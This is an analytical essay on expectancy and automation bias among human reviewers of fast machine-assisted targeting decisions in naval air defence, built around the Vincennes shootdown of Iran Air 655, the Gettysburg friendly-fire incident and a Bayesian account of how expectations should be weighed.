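# Expectancy bias in human review of fast autonomous targeting decisions

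## Tracks, machine recommendations and the human reviewer

Naval air defence means finding the aircraft and missiles around a warship, deciding which are attacking, and shooting those down before they reach it. Computers now do most of the finding and much of the sorting. People do the rest in the combat information center, the room where operators read sensor data and the captain or a delegate decides whether to fire. They have minutes, sometimes seconds, and the data often fit both an attacker and something harmless.

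Official inquiries found that expectation played a part in two cases where American cruisers fired on the wrong aircraft. On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board, after the crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) faults a senior officer for relying on juniors' reports "buttressed by his own preconceived perception of the threat". In December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets returning to their carrier, hitting one and just missing the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was working.

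Expectancy bias is the tendency to let expectations influence how one reads data more than they deserve to as evidence. A crew with a credible warning of an attack should be quicker to suspect one, but the crew is biased if the warning changes how they read the data itself, such as by making a climbing aircraft seem to descend.

Software adds a second source of expectation when a decision-support system recommends an identification or an action, which a human may accept or refuse. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes US Central Command's reported use of one such system, the Maven Smart System, in the war against Iran. It reportedly gave senior commanders the information for a decision in minutes instead of hours or days. The review step is the point at which a human can accept, refuse or delay a machine's recommendation to fire.

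### One contact, from detection to the order to stop

Suppose an aircraft takes off from a coastal airport used by both airliners and fighters, and turns toward a cruiser forty nautical miles away. At six nautical miles a minute, it will reach the cruiser in under seven minutes.

The cruiser carries Aegis, the US Navy's combined radar, computer and weapon-control system for air defence. Its radar can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The radar detects objects without human help, but each measurement is only a point, so the computer has to work out which points come from the same object. It joins them into a track, which Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, defines as the system's "sum total knowledge of an individual object": its position, velocity, type and, if known,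 whether it is friend or foe. The computer also gives each track a number that operators use when they talk to each other. These numbers can be mixed up, and *The Vicennes incident* explores whether those of Flight 655 and another aircraft were swapped in 1988.

The next step is identification, and combat systems do much of it by applying rules that people wrote beforehand. A crew generally knows the likely enemy, its weapons and roughly how it would attack. Combat systems store this knowledge as "doctrine", which Bath describes as a collection of rules for responding to sensor data. On the Vincennes, one rule sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query once a minute to tracks more than five miles away. IFF is a radio question that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The answer helps to identify the aircraft, but the lack of an answer proves nothing about its identity. Another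 rule labelled unidentified tracks "assumed enemy" if they were very high and moving at 1,150 knots or more.

In 1988, Aegis did not distinguish airliners from fighters. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, identifying the type of aircraft was "still a matter for human judgment". An operator read the transponder code, perhaps checked a flight schedule, and entered an identity into the system.

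Someone must then decide whether the aircraft is a threat. The computer compares the track's identity and motion with doctrine and works out which weapons could reach it. Officers order radio warnings and apply the rules of engagement. The 1988 rules required positive identification before a ship could fire, with an exception for an aircraft that committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. That exception is wide because officers infer intent from course, altitude and failure to answer, the same data that left the identity in doubt.

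On the Vincennes, only the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf, could release weapons. The captain turned a firing key, and the process was then automatic again. A combat system loads the missile with a common time and coordinate frame, ignites its motor and, if the missile has a radio link, opens it. Two missiles left the launcher 17 seconds after the captain turned the key and hit 21 seconds later.

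A person can still order a stop with Navy commands such as "break engage", "hold fire" and "cease fire". How much these can achieve after launch depends partly on the missile. Bath distinguishes missiles that fly on their own after launch from those that need target data or steering commands from the ship, and only the second kind gives the ship an obvious way to intervene. The order also has to come quickly. In 1988, only 38 seconds passed between key and impact, so an order given five minutes later would have been too late to save the aircraft. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the battle watch captain gave none of the three commands for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, Air Force Times reports. Calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

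### Why the data stay ambiguous

Neither a civil transponder code nor a missing code proves whether an aircraft is civilian or military. Military aircraft can switch their transponders off, and Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American units in April 1988 transmitted no code all day. Military aircraft can also transmit the codes that airliners use. U.S. Department of Defense investigators recorded Iranian military aircraft using every mode of IFF (identification friend or foe) and sometimes flying along commercial routes, while airliners changed codes as they crossed the Gulf.

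The IFF code may also be out of date. Watchstanders on the Gettysburg told investigators of "stale IFF video" and of IFF replies that did not match the tracks arriving over the ships' sensor network. The War Zone reports that those on duty during the shootdown did not know IFF was failing. Their screens showed no friendly reply, which a crew that trusts the equipment will take as evidence, but with the equipment broken, the missing reply had no value as evidence. A Navy official later said that the underlying software fault extended well beyond cruisers.

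Operators can also attribute an identification code to the wrong aircraft. An operator on the Vincennes queried an aircraft by setting a range gate, the window of distance from which the console accepted replies. The gate did not follow the selected track, so the operator had to keep moving it by hand. A gate left over an airfield could pick up a reply from a fighter on the runway after the airliner being queried had flown on. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* states as fact that this happened in 1988, when an operator attributed a military code from an aircraft on the ground to the one taking off. The 1988 investigation found that explanation plausible, partly because an atmospheric layer carried signals unusually far that day, but could not verify where the code came from.

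A single altitude reading of 9,000 feet is compatible with climbing, descending and level flight, so someone has to take at least two readings and remember the first. The large screens in front of the Vincennes's captain could not show altitude in real time. It appeared among other figures on a small numerical read-out. The trend can also be unclear, because the measurements are noisy and tracking software has to smooth them. Bath explains that heavy smoothing gives steady estimates but copes badly with an aircraft that manoeuvres, while light smoothing keeps up with the manoeuvre but lets more noise through.

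Radio warnings often cannot settle whether an aircraft is a threat. An airliner's crew may not be listening on the distress frequency. If they are, they may not realise that the message is for them, since the warnings in use in 1988 did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. Locking on with a fire-control radar alarms a fighter pilot, but airliners do not normally carry a receiver that would detect it. Complying with a warning can also be dangerous. In June 1988 a British Airways flight near Dubai turned as the frigate USS Halyburton had instructed and soon had a near miss with another civilian aircraft.

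In the month before the Flight 655 shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 such challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial aircraft. Anyone who had worked through that month had good reason to think that a challenged aircraft was probably military, and had very little practice dealing with commercial ones.

### Approval, veto and automatic fire

Human and machine can divide the final decision to fire in three ways. A human may have to approve each shot. The machine may signal that it is about to fire and give a human a limited time to veto. Or it may fire on anything that matches its settings until somebody switches it off.

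Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, use a finer scale of five levels, which they take from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. On the first three levels, nothing fires without a human decision about that target. The human chooses the target alone, chooses it from a list that the program offers, or approves the program's choice. The other two levels are the timed veto and fully automatic fire. Writers often call these positions "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", but usage is inconsistent, and Bode and Watts themselves put approval before attack "on the loop" in one place and "in the loop" in another. It is safer to classify a system by whether it fires when the human does nothing, as it does under a veto but not under approval.

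They also argue that approval at machine speed can become a timed veto in practice. Read literally, that goes too far, since an officer who freezes blocks the shot if approval is required but permits it if the officer only has a veto. The claim is more convincing as a description of how the officer uses the time, because someone with four seconds and a recommendation on the screen is mostly looking for a reason to say no.

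One ship can use several arrangements at once and change between them with a switch. During the 1988 engagement, the Vincennes's missiles needed the captain's key. Its one working close-in gun, a last defence against whatever gets past the missiles, was in automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" on. Official statements can leave it unclear which arrangement is meant. Lord Astor of Hever told the British Parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even for Phalanx, a close-in gun that can detect targets and fire by itself. "Authorise" could mean judging a single target or deciding to turn the gun on.

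There is pressure to reduce human involvement. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains its ships, praises Aegis for automation that "minimizes operator dependency" and allows "almost instantaneous decisions to engage". Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would not call a weapon autonomous as such if it finds a target and leaves the decision to a human. That definition is fair, but giving a human a button is not enough to establish meaningful human control, a standard whose content is disputed. The reviewer sees the target only through the interface, meaning the screens and controls an operator uses to monitor and override the system.

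### Three biases, and a label that causes one of them

Expectancy bias can occur without machine advice, as in this hypothetical case. An intelligence briefing tells a watch officer to expect a drone raid from the east around midnight. At ten past midnight, a slow contact appears in the east at 2,100 feet and climbs to 2,300, then 2,400. He reports it as descending. The briefing gave him good reason to suspect the contact, but not to report a descent when the altitude readings were rising.

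Automation bias is following a machine's output, or relying on its lack of an alert, when available evidence shows it to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues separate errors of commission, where people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because no alert came. For example, a system marks a track hostile and recommends firing. The reviewer's own display shows a steady climb along an airway and a valid civil code, but she presses "accept" because the system has been right all week, which is an error of commission. Ignoring a missile in plain view because no alarm sounded would be an error of omission.

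Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a reviewer rejects a machine's advice when it is right. For example, a system correctly advises holding fire because the track is probably a friendly helicopter, but the officer remembers that the system mislabelled a helicopter last month, overrules it and shoots.

The 1988 investigation of the Vincennes does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that the crew showed algorithm aversion by rejecting Aegis's correct identification of an airliner. Aegis had the right altitude and the aircraft's civil code, but it could not identify types of aircraft, so it gave the crew no such identification to reject. The crew misinterpreted the data, which needs a different remedy from algorithm aversion.

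The biases also interact, because a label on a screen itself creates an expectation. A standing order in the Gulf in 1988 had crews mark every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Such a label records where an aircraft came from but looks like a finding about what it is. The head of Central Command moved to correct the order after the shootdown. Even the label "unknown" can lead a crew to expect an enemy. The Gettysburg's screens showed the returning jets as "unknown", and the crew, in the middle of a missile attack, "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles", according to the Navy report quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A label may also be one operator's guess. General George Crist of Central Command observed that once somebody on the Vincennes had entered "F-14", the entry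 became a "positive, authoritative identification".

This is harder to guard against than plain deference, because a supervisor can notice when a reviewer accepts a recommendation without looking at the data. A reviewer who looks at the data but lets the label influence how they read it will sincerely report having checked. The same warning may also count twice, if it shaped both the rule that produced the label and the expectations of an officer who attended the same briefing.

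Suppose a machine wrongly recommends firing on one harmless track in a hundred. If a reviewer reads the data afresh and lets through one in ten of those errors, one harmless track in a thousand is fired on. If the machine's label leads the reviewer to let through nine in ten, the figure rises to nine in a thousand, and the review removes only a tenth of the errors. Bath similarly argues that several layers of defence multiply the chance of a kill only if they fail independently, which is why designers use different technologies in each. A human reviewer is meant to provide the same independence, but may add little in a few seconds if expectation, including the one the machine has just supplied, shapes what he or she sees.

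## How to find out whether expectation changed a reading: the Vincennes case

The Vincennes case is unusually good for studying expectancy bias because the ship's computers recorded the altitude, speed and transponder code of Flight 655 while the crew were reporting them. U.S. Department of Defense investigators could also work out which buttons most operators pressed and which figures their read-outs showed.

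The tapes did not capture what the captain, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer did at their consoles. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis that draws on interviews with the captain, reports that the ship also had no voice recording of the internal circuit over which operators spoke to him. The investigators therefore depended on memory for what he heard.

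The tapes show that the aircraft climbed from take-off until the first missile hit it. The captain fired after hearing that it was descending. Expectation could have caused that mistaken report, but so could an accidental misreading or an altitude reading from another aircraft, and each cause would leave different evidence.

### What the crew had reason to expect

The crew had several reasons to expect an air attack that morning, and some of them were good. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Commanders then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait to be shot at. U.S. Department of Defense investigators listed the attack on the Stark among the grounds for the captain's decision to fire.

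The F-14s were a more recent worry. On 25 June 1988 Iran moved at least one of these fighters to Bandar Abbas, the airport Flight 655 used. F-14s flew a patrol from there every day until 2 July, and three of those patrols began at 10:30 a.m. Flight 655 took off at 10:17. Intelligence staff had told the Vincennes crew that Iran was adapting aircraft to attack ships, and had warned of an unusual attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The crew also knew that Iranian F-14s had answered IFF queries with the military code 1100.

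At about 9:45 Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, and at 10:13 the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats. The airliner took off four minutes later and headed toward the ships. In April, Iranian fighters had flown from the same airfield during a battle at sea, so the new aircraft looked like part of the attack. An Iranian patrol plane about 60 miles to the west was well placed to pass on targeting information. At 10:20 one of the Vincennes's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

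One expectation was especially hard to correct. A 1986 supplement to the local orders warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally "up to the point of attack". Normal behaviour, such as a steady climb along an airway, would not reassure a crew that took this literally, because it would fit an attacker about as well as an airliner.

The crew had much less reason to expect an airliner. Their command had first sent ships the airline timetable on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. The identification supervisor, who was responsible for identifying each track, checked the timetable when the aircraft appeared. This was a sensible check, but it turned up no matching flight because Flight 655 was 27 minutes late.

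### What the tapes recorded and what people reported

The table compares the tapes with the crew's reports. Times are local, and distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes. "Recorded" marks words the ship captured on a radio circuit, and "recalled" marks what people told the investigators afterwards. The last column is also based on recollection, and the timing of its entries is approximate.

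| Time and range | Ship's tapes (civil code 6760 throughout) | What operators reported | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17, 47 miles | 900 ft | Recalled: civil code 6675; talk of an F-14 or F-4 | Nothing yet |
| 10:19, 40 miles | 4,000 ft, 303 knots | Recorded: 4,000 ft, 303 knots | Nothing yet |
| 10:20, 34 miles | 6,160 ft, 334 knots | Recalled: military code 1100, "possible F-14" | An F-14 is approaching and not answering |
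| 10:21, 29 miles | 7,000 ft, 350 knots | Recorded: 7,000 ft, 350 knots. Recalled: an officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) | It is an F-14; it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 10:22, 25 to 20 miles | 8,400 to 10,000 ft, 360 knots | Recorded: 9,000 ft, then 10,000 ft, 360 knots. Recalled: 12,000 ft, then falling | It has left its route and seems to be moving to attack |
| 10:23, 16 to 14 miles | 11,230 to 12,000 ft, 371 to 382 knots | Recalled: 11,000 ft; 7,700 ft; 7,800 ft at 450 knots | It is descending and speeding up |
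| 10:24, 12 to 10 miles | 12,370 to 12,950 ft, 380 to 385 knots | Recorded: 385 knots. Recalled: 10,000 ft; 7,800 ft at 445 knots; 6,000 to 7,000 ft | The same; he turns the firing key at 10:24:05 |
| 10:24:43, 8 miles | 13,500 ft, 383 knots; missile hits | Recalled: 7,000 ft at 6 miles | |

The operators were right every time the ship recorded them giving an altitude or speed. Their radio warnings to the aircraft gave altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, all of which match the tapes. Even at 10:24 an operator was correctly broadcasting a speed of 385 knots. The investigators' timeline cites no recording of anyone reporting a descent. Somebody almost certainly did report one, because three people said so within weeks: the man who made the reports, the adviser who passed them on and the captain who heard them. But the exact figures that people remembered are much less trustworthy.

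One operator's recollections differ from the recordings of the warnings he issued on the military distress frequency. In the recordings, he gives the aircraft's altitude as 7,000 feet at 10:21 and 9,000 feet at 10:22. He later recalled that it had reached 12,000 feet at 25 miles and descended between 25 and 20 miles. He also remembered broadcasting speeds about 100 knots slower than those his colleague gave on the civil frequency, but the recorded speeds are almost identical.

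The recollections of 7,800 feet are another reason to treat memory with caution. At least four operators remembered the aircraft at that altitude, at ranges from about 15 miles down to 6. The aircraft did pass through 7,800 feet, but only as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. U.S. Department of Defense investigators concluded that the air controllers' supervisor had remembered this moment and placed it before the impact. The ship's message that evening also gave 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots and civil code 6675. The identification supervisor testified to the same altitude, speed and code. He may have supplied these details for the message or picked them up from it, but either way the message and his testimony are not independent evidence.

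### Who could see the altitude

An operator who reports a wrong altitude may have misread a display, repeated what a colleague said, or had no altitude to read. The radar system controller reported hearing that the target had dropped to 5,000 or 6,000 feet, but his console did not show altitude. His statement is evidence of what people in the room were saying, so it would be a mistake to count him as another witness to a descent.

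The captain relied on his team for the aircraft's altitude. His attention and his screen were on the gunboats, and he did not normally use the small numerical read-out at his own console because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. He had put his most trusted air-warfare officer beside him as an adviser. That officer did not check the read-out directly in front of him, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. He explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning people he knew to be reliable.

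Most of the reports therefore came from one man, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture and did have a read-out. Once the aircraft was about 15 miles away, he called out updates at every pause on the circuit so that the officers would not forget it while they fought the boats. By the end he was reportedly yelling. Three other watchstanders supported his account of a descent, but the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, doubted that they had all reached it independently.

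Another officer looked at the same track at 10:21 and saw it climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told the captain and the adviser that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. This officer had been through the same briefings and gunfight, so the crew's shared expectation did not stop him from seeing the climb, but it may have made his warning easier to set aside.

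### How USS Sides read the same aircraft

The frigate USS Sides is the nearest thing to a control group. It was about 18 miles from the Vincennes, and its crew followed the aircraft on the ship's own radar. Every American ship entering the Gulf received a briefing on past incidents and current intelligence, and at 10:21 the crew of the Sides also heard the Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14.

The crew of the Sides still saw the aircraft climb. One sailor queried it, read an altitude of 7,000 feet and a civil code, and took it for a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for Iran Air's regular service. He and a shipmate said they had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember it. Another man described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. The captain noted its altitude as 11,000 feet, decided it was no threat and turned his attention to the Iranian patrol plane.

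The Sides shows that hearing the label "F-14" was not enough to make a crew see a descent, but it does not show much more than that. Its captain based his judgment on how far from his ship the aircraft would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and precedent. All of those reasons would also hold for an F-14, so he did not need to recognise an airliner. He was also not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not coming straight at him.

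The U.S. Department of Defense investigators had no data tapes from the Sides, although *the psychology of uss vincennes incident* (2014), a blog post, says that the Vincennes's recorded data was identical to the data from the Sides. The investigators did have statements from the Sides's crew, which supported the climb and the civil code. Her crew were under less pressure than the Vincennes's and had less reason to see an attack, but their statements still contained errors. Her tactical action officer remembered the aircraft at about 10,000 feet soon after take-off, when the Vincennes's tapes showed it at 2,500. Her sailors recalled the code as 6700, 6707 or 6710.

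### Scenario fulfillment

The Navy's investigators sought a psychological explanation after they found that the tapes contradicted witnesses' testimony. They asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's Medical Corps, who reached Bahrain after the formal hearing had closed. Drawing on their analysis, the U.S. Department of Defense report says that the coordinator "appears to have distorted data flow" in an unconscious attempt to fit the evidence to a scenario he already believed, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". By their account, it began with the report of a military code at 10:20, which convinced him that the aircraft was an F-14.

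General Crist of Central Command thought expectation was the most reasonable explanation available for the coordinator's report. Crist reasoned that the coordinator could not have been reporting from his read-out, because it would have shown a steady climb. On this view, the mind may reject data that do not fit its expectations.

The University of Michigan psychologist Richard Nisbett told Congress that both captain and crew had suffered from expectancy bias, according to *the psychology of uss vincennes incident*, a secondhand account of his testimony. Utne Reader's *How Missed Details Led to the USS Vincennes Incident*, a book excerpt, also presents the shootdown as a case of expectancy bias.

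Some evidence does support the idea that expectation changed the readings. The altitudes that people remembered from the last minute are almost all too low and the speeds too high, as one would expect if believing that a fighter was attacking had biased them. After the report of a military code, the coordinator also queried the aircraft again and got only a civil code, yet within about a minute he was telling other units that it was an F-14. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fighter can transmit a civil code, but it does show that he had decided what the aircraft was.

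The timing of the errors fits expectation less well. If belief in an F-14 was enough to distort the altitude, the distortion should have started around 10:20. But operators broadcast correct, rising altitudes for the next two minutes, and in one warning at 10:22 they addressed the aircraft as an Iranian fighter but gave its correct altitude. The coordinator remembered 11,000 feet at 15 miles, which is about right. His reports went wrong only in the last half-minute or so, when the aircraft was closest and the room was loudest.

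Stress therefore has to be part of the explanation, and the investigators never separated it from expectation. The tapes show an error that had nothing to do with beliefs about the aircraft. In the last minute before launch, the officer coordinating the ship's air defence, who was inexperienced in the job, pressed "engage" four times without first selecting a weapon, and each time the system prompted him to select one. If crew members were making mistakes like this, they could also have made mistakes with numbers.

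The investigators themselves suggested such a mistake. The coordinator might have called out only the range and been misheard, or he might have swapped range and altitude on his read-out. His own figures fit this well. He recalled an altitude of 11,000 feet at 15 miles, no change until 11 miles, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. Crist gives the reported rate of descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate somebody would get by reading miles as thousands of feet. This explanation also answers Crist's objection, because the coordinator could have been reading the wrong line on the right display.

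Such a swap could happen to an operator who expected nothing. It would not explain the recollections of 7,800 feet or 445 knots, though faulty memory might. Expectation may have mattered more in what happened next. A report that an aircraft had suddenly dived after climbing for six minutes should have prompted someone to check again, but a dive was what the crew feared from an F-14, and the adviser repeated the report to the captain as fact.

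### A track number that moved to another aircraft

The captain, Will Rogers, has a different explanation, that the crew read "descending" correctly but from the wrong aircraft. Ships and aircraft shared their tracks over a data link. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while the Sides reported it as 4131. Within about a minute of take-off, Aegis automatically merged the two tracks under 4131 and released 4474, without alerting the operators.

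At 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester reused the number 4474 on the link for a different aircraft, a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. According to the account Rogers gave Dotterway, this was a US Navy A-6 attack jet, and it was descending at the time. When the airliner was about 20 miles off, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and answered that it was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

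Parts of this are well established. The tapes show that one of the Vincennes's consoles called up track 4474 for five seconds at 10:22. The read-out would have shown an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to that aircraft's speed and well above the airliner's. The public version of the report, which the U.S. Department of Defense released in 1988, included the five-second call-up and the coordinator's memory that the airliner's number had changed. It left out the entries on how the link had changed the number and on the Manchester's use of the old one, so readers at the time could not have reconstructed the whole sequence.

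The investigators concluded that no track crossover had occurred, because two objects never carried the number 4131 at once. This rebuttal is weaker than it sounds, since Rogers's explanation requires only that somebody asked about the old number after it had passed to another aircraft.

Even so, the explanation fits poorly with the reports that mattered most. The coordinator was calling out ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles, which were right or nearly right for the airliner. Had he been reading the jet's data, the same read-out would have shown about 110 miles. The times do not match either. Aegis dropped 4474 forty seconds after the call-up, by about 10:23:45 at the latest, and the coordinator began reporting a descent at about that moment or just after. The tapes also give only one altitude for the jet, which cannot show a descent. The claim that the jet was descending comes from Rogers, who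 had an obvious interest in the question and was speaking years later.

Dotterway tried to settle the matter statistically by comparing 18 altitudes recalled by crew members with those on the tapes. On the tapes, altitude rose almost steadily with time (a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be a straight line upward). The recalled altitudes tended to fall, with a correlation of -0.49. She then removed the recollections that agreed with the tapes, along with two that fitted neither pattern, and found that the rest fitted a steady descent well. Because one aircraft cannot climb and descend at once, she concluded that the crew had been looking at two aircraft.

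This reasoning is circular, because discarding the recollections that show a climb will naturally make the rest look less like one. The result also depends heavily on one operator's memory of 12,000 feet at 25 miles. Recalculating from her table gives a correlation between altitude and range of about 0.8 for the nine recollections she kept, but only about 0.3 without his. The same operator was recorded saying 9,000 feet in that minute. One of the two recollections she removed as misfits was the coordinator's memory of 10,000 feet at 10 miles, so her final set has nothing from the person who made the decisive reports.

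The reused track number may still have contributed to the mistaken idea that the aircraft was descending. Somebody could have read out the jet's figures at 10:22 and started that idea, which the coordinator then took up. This would fit the recollections of two operators, who remembered the altitude falling at around 20 miles. Expectation and the track number would then both be part of the explanation. But the investigators' report gives no testimony from the operator who called up 4474 about what he saw or said. The tapes are also blank for the consoles of the captain and his closest advisers, where someone could have called up the number again.

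### An identification that Aegis never made

Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so Kahn and colleagues are wrong to claim that the crew rejected a correct identification. Operators assigned the track's labels. At 10:17 one marked it "unknown assumed enemy", as the standing order required, and at 10:20 another tagged it as an F-14 on the large screen. The U.S. Department of Defense timeline has no entry showing that Aegis classified the aircraft as civilian.

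Their claim is partly right. Aegis held better data than the captain received, and the investigators wrote that if he had used the system as his only source of tactical information, he "might not have engaged". But the data reached him through people and had changed by then, so he did not see the machine's own data and decide against them. Judging by his testimony, the adviser did not distrust Aegis either. He trusted his colleagues and saw no need to check them.

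Saying that the crew rejected the machine therefore explains very little here. It describes the gap between the tapes and the reports but not how the gap arose, and it doesn't explain why one officer read the climb correctly or why the warnings to the aircraft repeated the machine's figures. It also points to the wrong remedy, since training a crew to trust a machine's identifications would not have helped on 3 July, when the only identification on the screen was a wrong one that the crew had entered.

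### How an investigator can reuse the comparison

An investigator should start with the equipment's recordings, then turn to memory. It helps to take statements separately and before anyone circulates a summary, because a figure like 7,800 feet can spread from one message through a whole crew. Voice recordings of internal circuits matter as much as sensor data. The Vincennes had good recordings of its communications with other ships and aircraft, but nobody recorded the internal circuit used for the conversation that led to the launch.

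The investigator should then trace each report to its source by asking which display the person had, whether it showed the figure in question, and whether the person read the figure there or heard it from someone else. On the Vincennes, the apparent witnesses to a descent included one man who insisted on it, a few people who may have been following his lead, and at least one who could not see the altitude at all.

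Errors that expectation does not predict are also useful, because they show roughly how often this crew, in these conditions, got numbers wrong. Several people on the Vincennes, for example, misremembered the civil code as 6675, which made the aircraft neither more nor less threatening. The more strongly the remaining errors lean toward what people feared, the more plausible expectancy bias becomes as an explanation. The altitudes from the final minute lean that way, but with so few independent witnesses the pattern is only suggestive.

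It is hardest to tell whether an error would have happened without the expectation, and the answer differs from one error to the next. The military code probably came from another aircraft through a badly set range gate, and an operator who did not fear F-14s would have read the same 1100 on his indicator. The actual operator read the code correctly, but knowing that Iranian F-14s used it led him to identify the wrong aircraft. The altitude error was a misreport, since somebody reported a dive when his display showed a climb. He may have confused range with altitude, which could have produced the wrong figure whatever he expected. But a crew expecting an airliner would probably have checked the report of a dive.

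The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether the wrong altitude caused the shootdown. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The Chairman thought it unlikely to have been decisive, given how little time was left and how much else was uncertain. He also thought that the crew would have acted no differently if nobody had ever said "F-14", because the track would have stayed "assumed hostile" and kept coming. In his view, the captain had to treat the aircraft as a threat until somebody proved otherwise. The captain's conduct counts a little against the Chairman's view. He had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off when the aircraft reached that distance because the ship had detected no radar emissions to confirm that it was a fighter. He fired roughly a minute and a half later, within 20 or 30 seconds of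 the first report that it was descending. That timing is consistent with the report having persuaded him to fire, but he was also running out of time, because he believed that his missiles would become less effective inside 10 miles.

All of this comes from people who already knew that the aircraft was an airliner. That knowledge makes the civil code and the steady climb more noticeable than the unanswered warnings and the patrol plane. The investigators also had to estimate the times of some events, and they cautioned that a few may be in the wrong order. The order matters when an explanation depends on what somebody heard in the last 30 seconds.

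Inquiries into mistakes also leave out the times when the same expectation was correct. On 18 April 1988 the cruiser USS Wainwright fired on an Iranian F-4 fighter from Bandar Abbas that had ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching, much as Flight 655 later appeared to do. A fair estimate of how far expectation misleads crews would have to include such cases, and all the encounters in which a crew expected an attack, read the data correctly and held fire.

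## How to calculate what an expectation should weigh in the seconds available

An expectation of attack is information, and a crew that ignored it would make worse decisions. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the weight the expectation should have. It also shows where bias begins, because it separates what the crew believed beforehand from what the data add.

The prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis, such as "this aircraft is attacking", before reading the present data. The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 1 in 20 means odds of 1 to 19, and each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds:

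odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if the aircraft is attacking, divided by the chance of seeing it if the aircraft is harmless. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of whether the aircraft is attacking.

### One aircraft and two altitude reports

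Suppose one in 20 aircraft approaching a ship in a certain way is attacking. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) One such aircraft does not answer radio warnings. If 90% of attackers would stay silent, and 45% of harmless aircraft would too because their crews are not listening, silence doubles the odds that it is attacking. If ten in eleven attackers would be descending at this range, and ten in eleven harmless aircraft would be climbing, a climb then divides those odds by 10 and a descent multiplies them by 10.

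| What the captain learns | Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| No reply to warnings | 2 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Then a correct report of "climbing" | 1/10 | 0.2 to 19 | 1% |
| Or a misread "descending", taken at face value | 10 | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| Or "descending" from an operator who would have said so whatever the data | 1 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |

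In both of the last two rows, the captain hears a trained operator say "descending". But if the operator expects an attack so strongly that he would have said it anyway, his report provides no evidence, and the probability should stay at its value after the silence.

Most real operators would fall in between. Suppose one reads his display properly four times in five, and otherwise says "descending" because that is what he expects. His "descending" now has a likelihood ratio of only 3.4, and the probability of attack is 26%, so even a small bias removes much of the report's value. His "climbing" still divides the odds by 10, because he never says it out of expectation. A report that goes against what everybody expects therefore deserves more weight than one that fits. On the Vincennes, the officer who jumped up to say that the aircraft might be commercial was making such a report.

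### Counting the expectation twice

An expectation becomes a bias when the same warning is counted twice. The intelligence warning is fully counted once it raises the prior to 1 in 20. If it also makes an operator see a descent, the captain multiplies the odds by 10 for a report that only repeats the warning. He then puts the probability at 51% when the evidence supports 9.5%.

An operator can still use the prior in his own judgment. If the altitude figures are erratic, "probably hostile, given the briefing" may be a sensible conclusion. But if he reports that conclusion as a reading, a captain who attended the same briefing will apply the prior again. The prior is counted only once if one person applies it and everyone else reports data.

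Repeated warnings can cause a similar error. If an airliner's crew did not hear the first warning, they probably will not hear the second, so a second silence should barely change the odds that the aircraft is hostile. A captain who doubled those odds for each of five unanswered warnings would raise the probability from 5% to 63%, despite learning little after the first.

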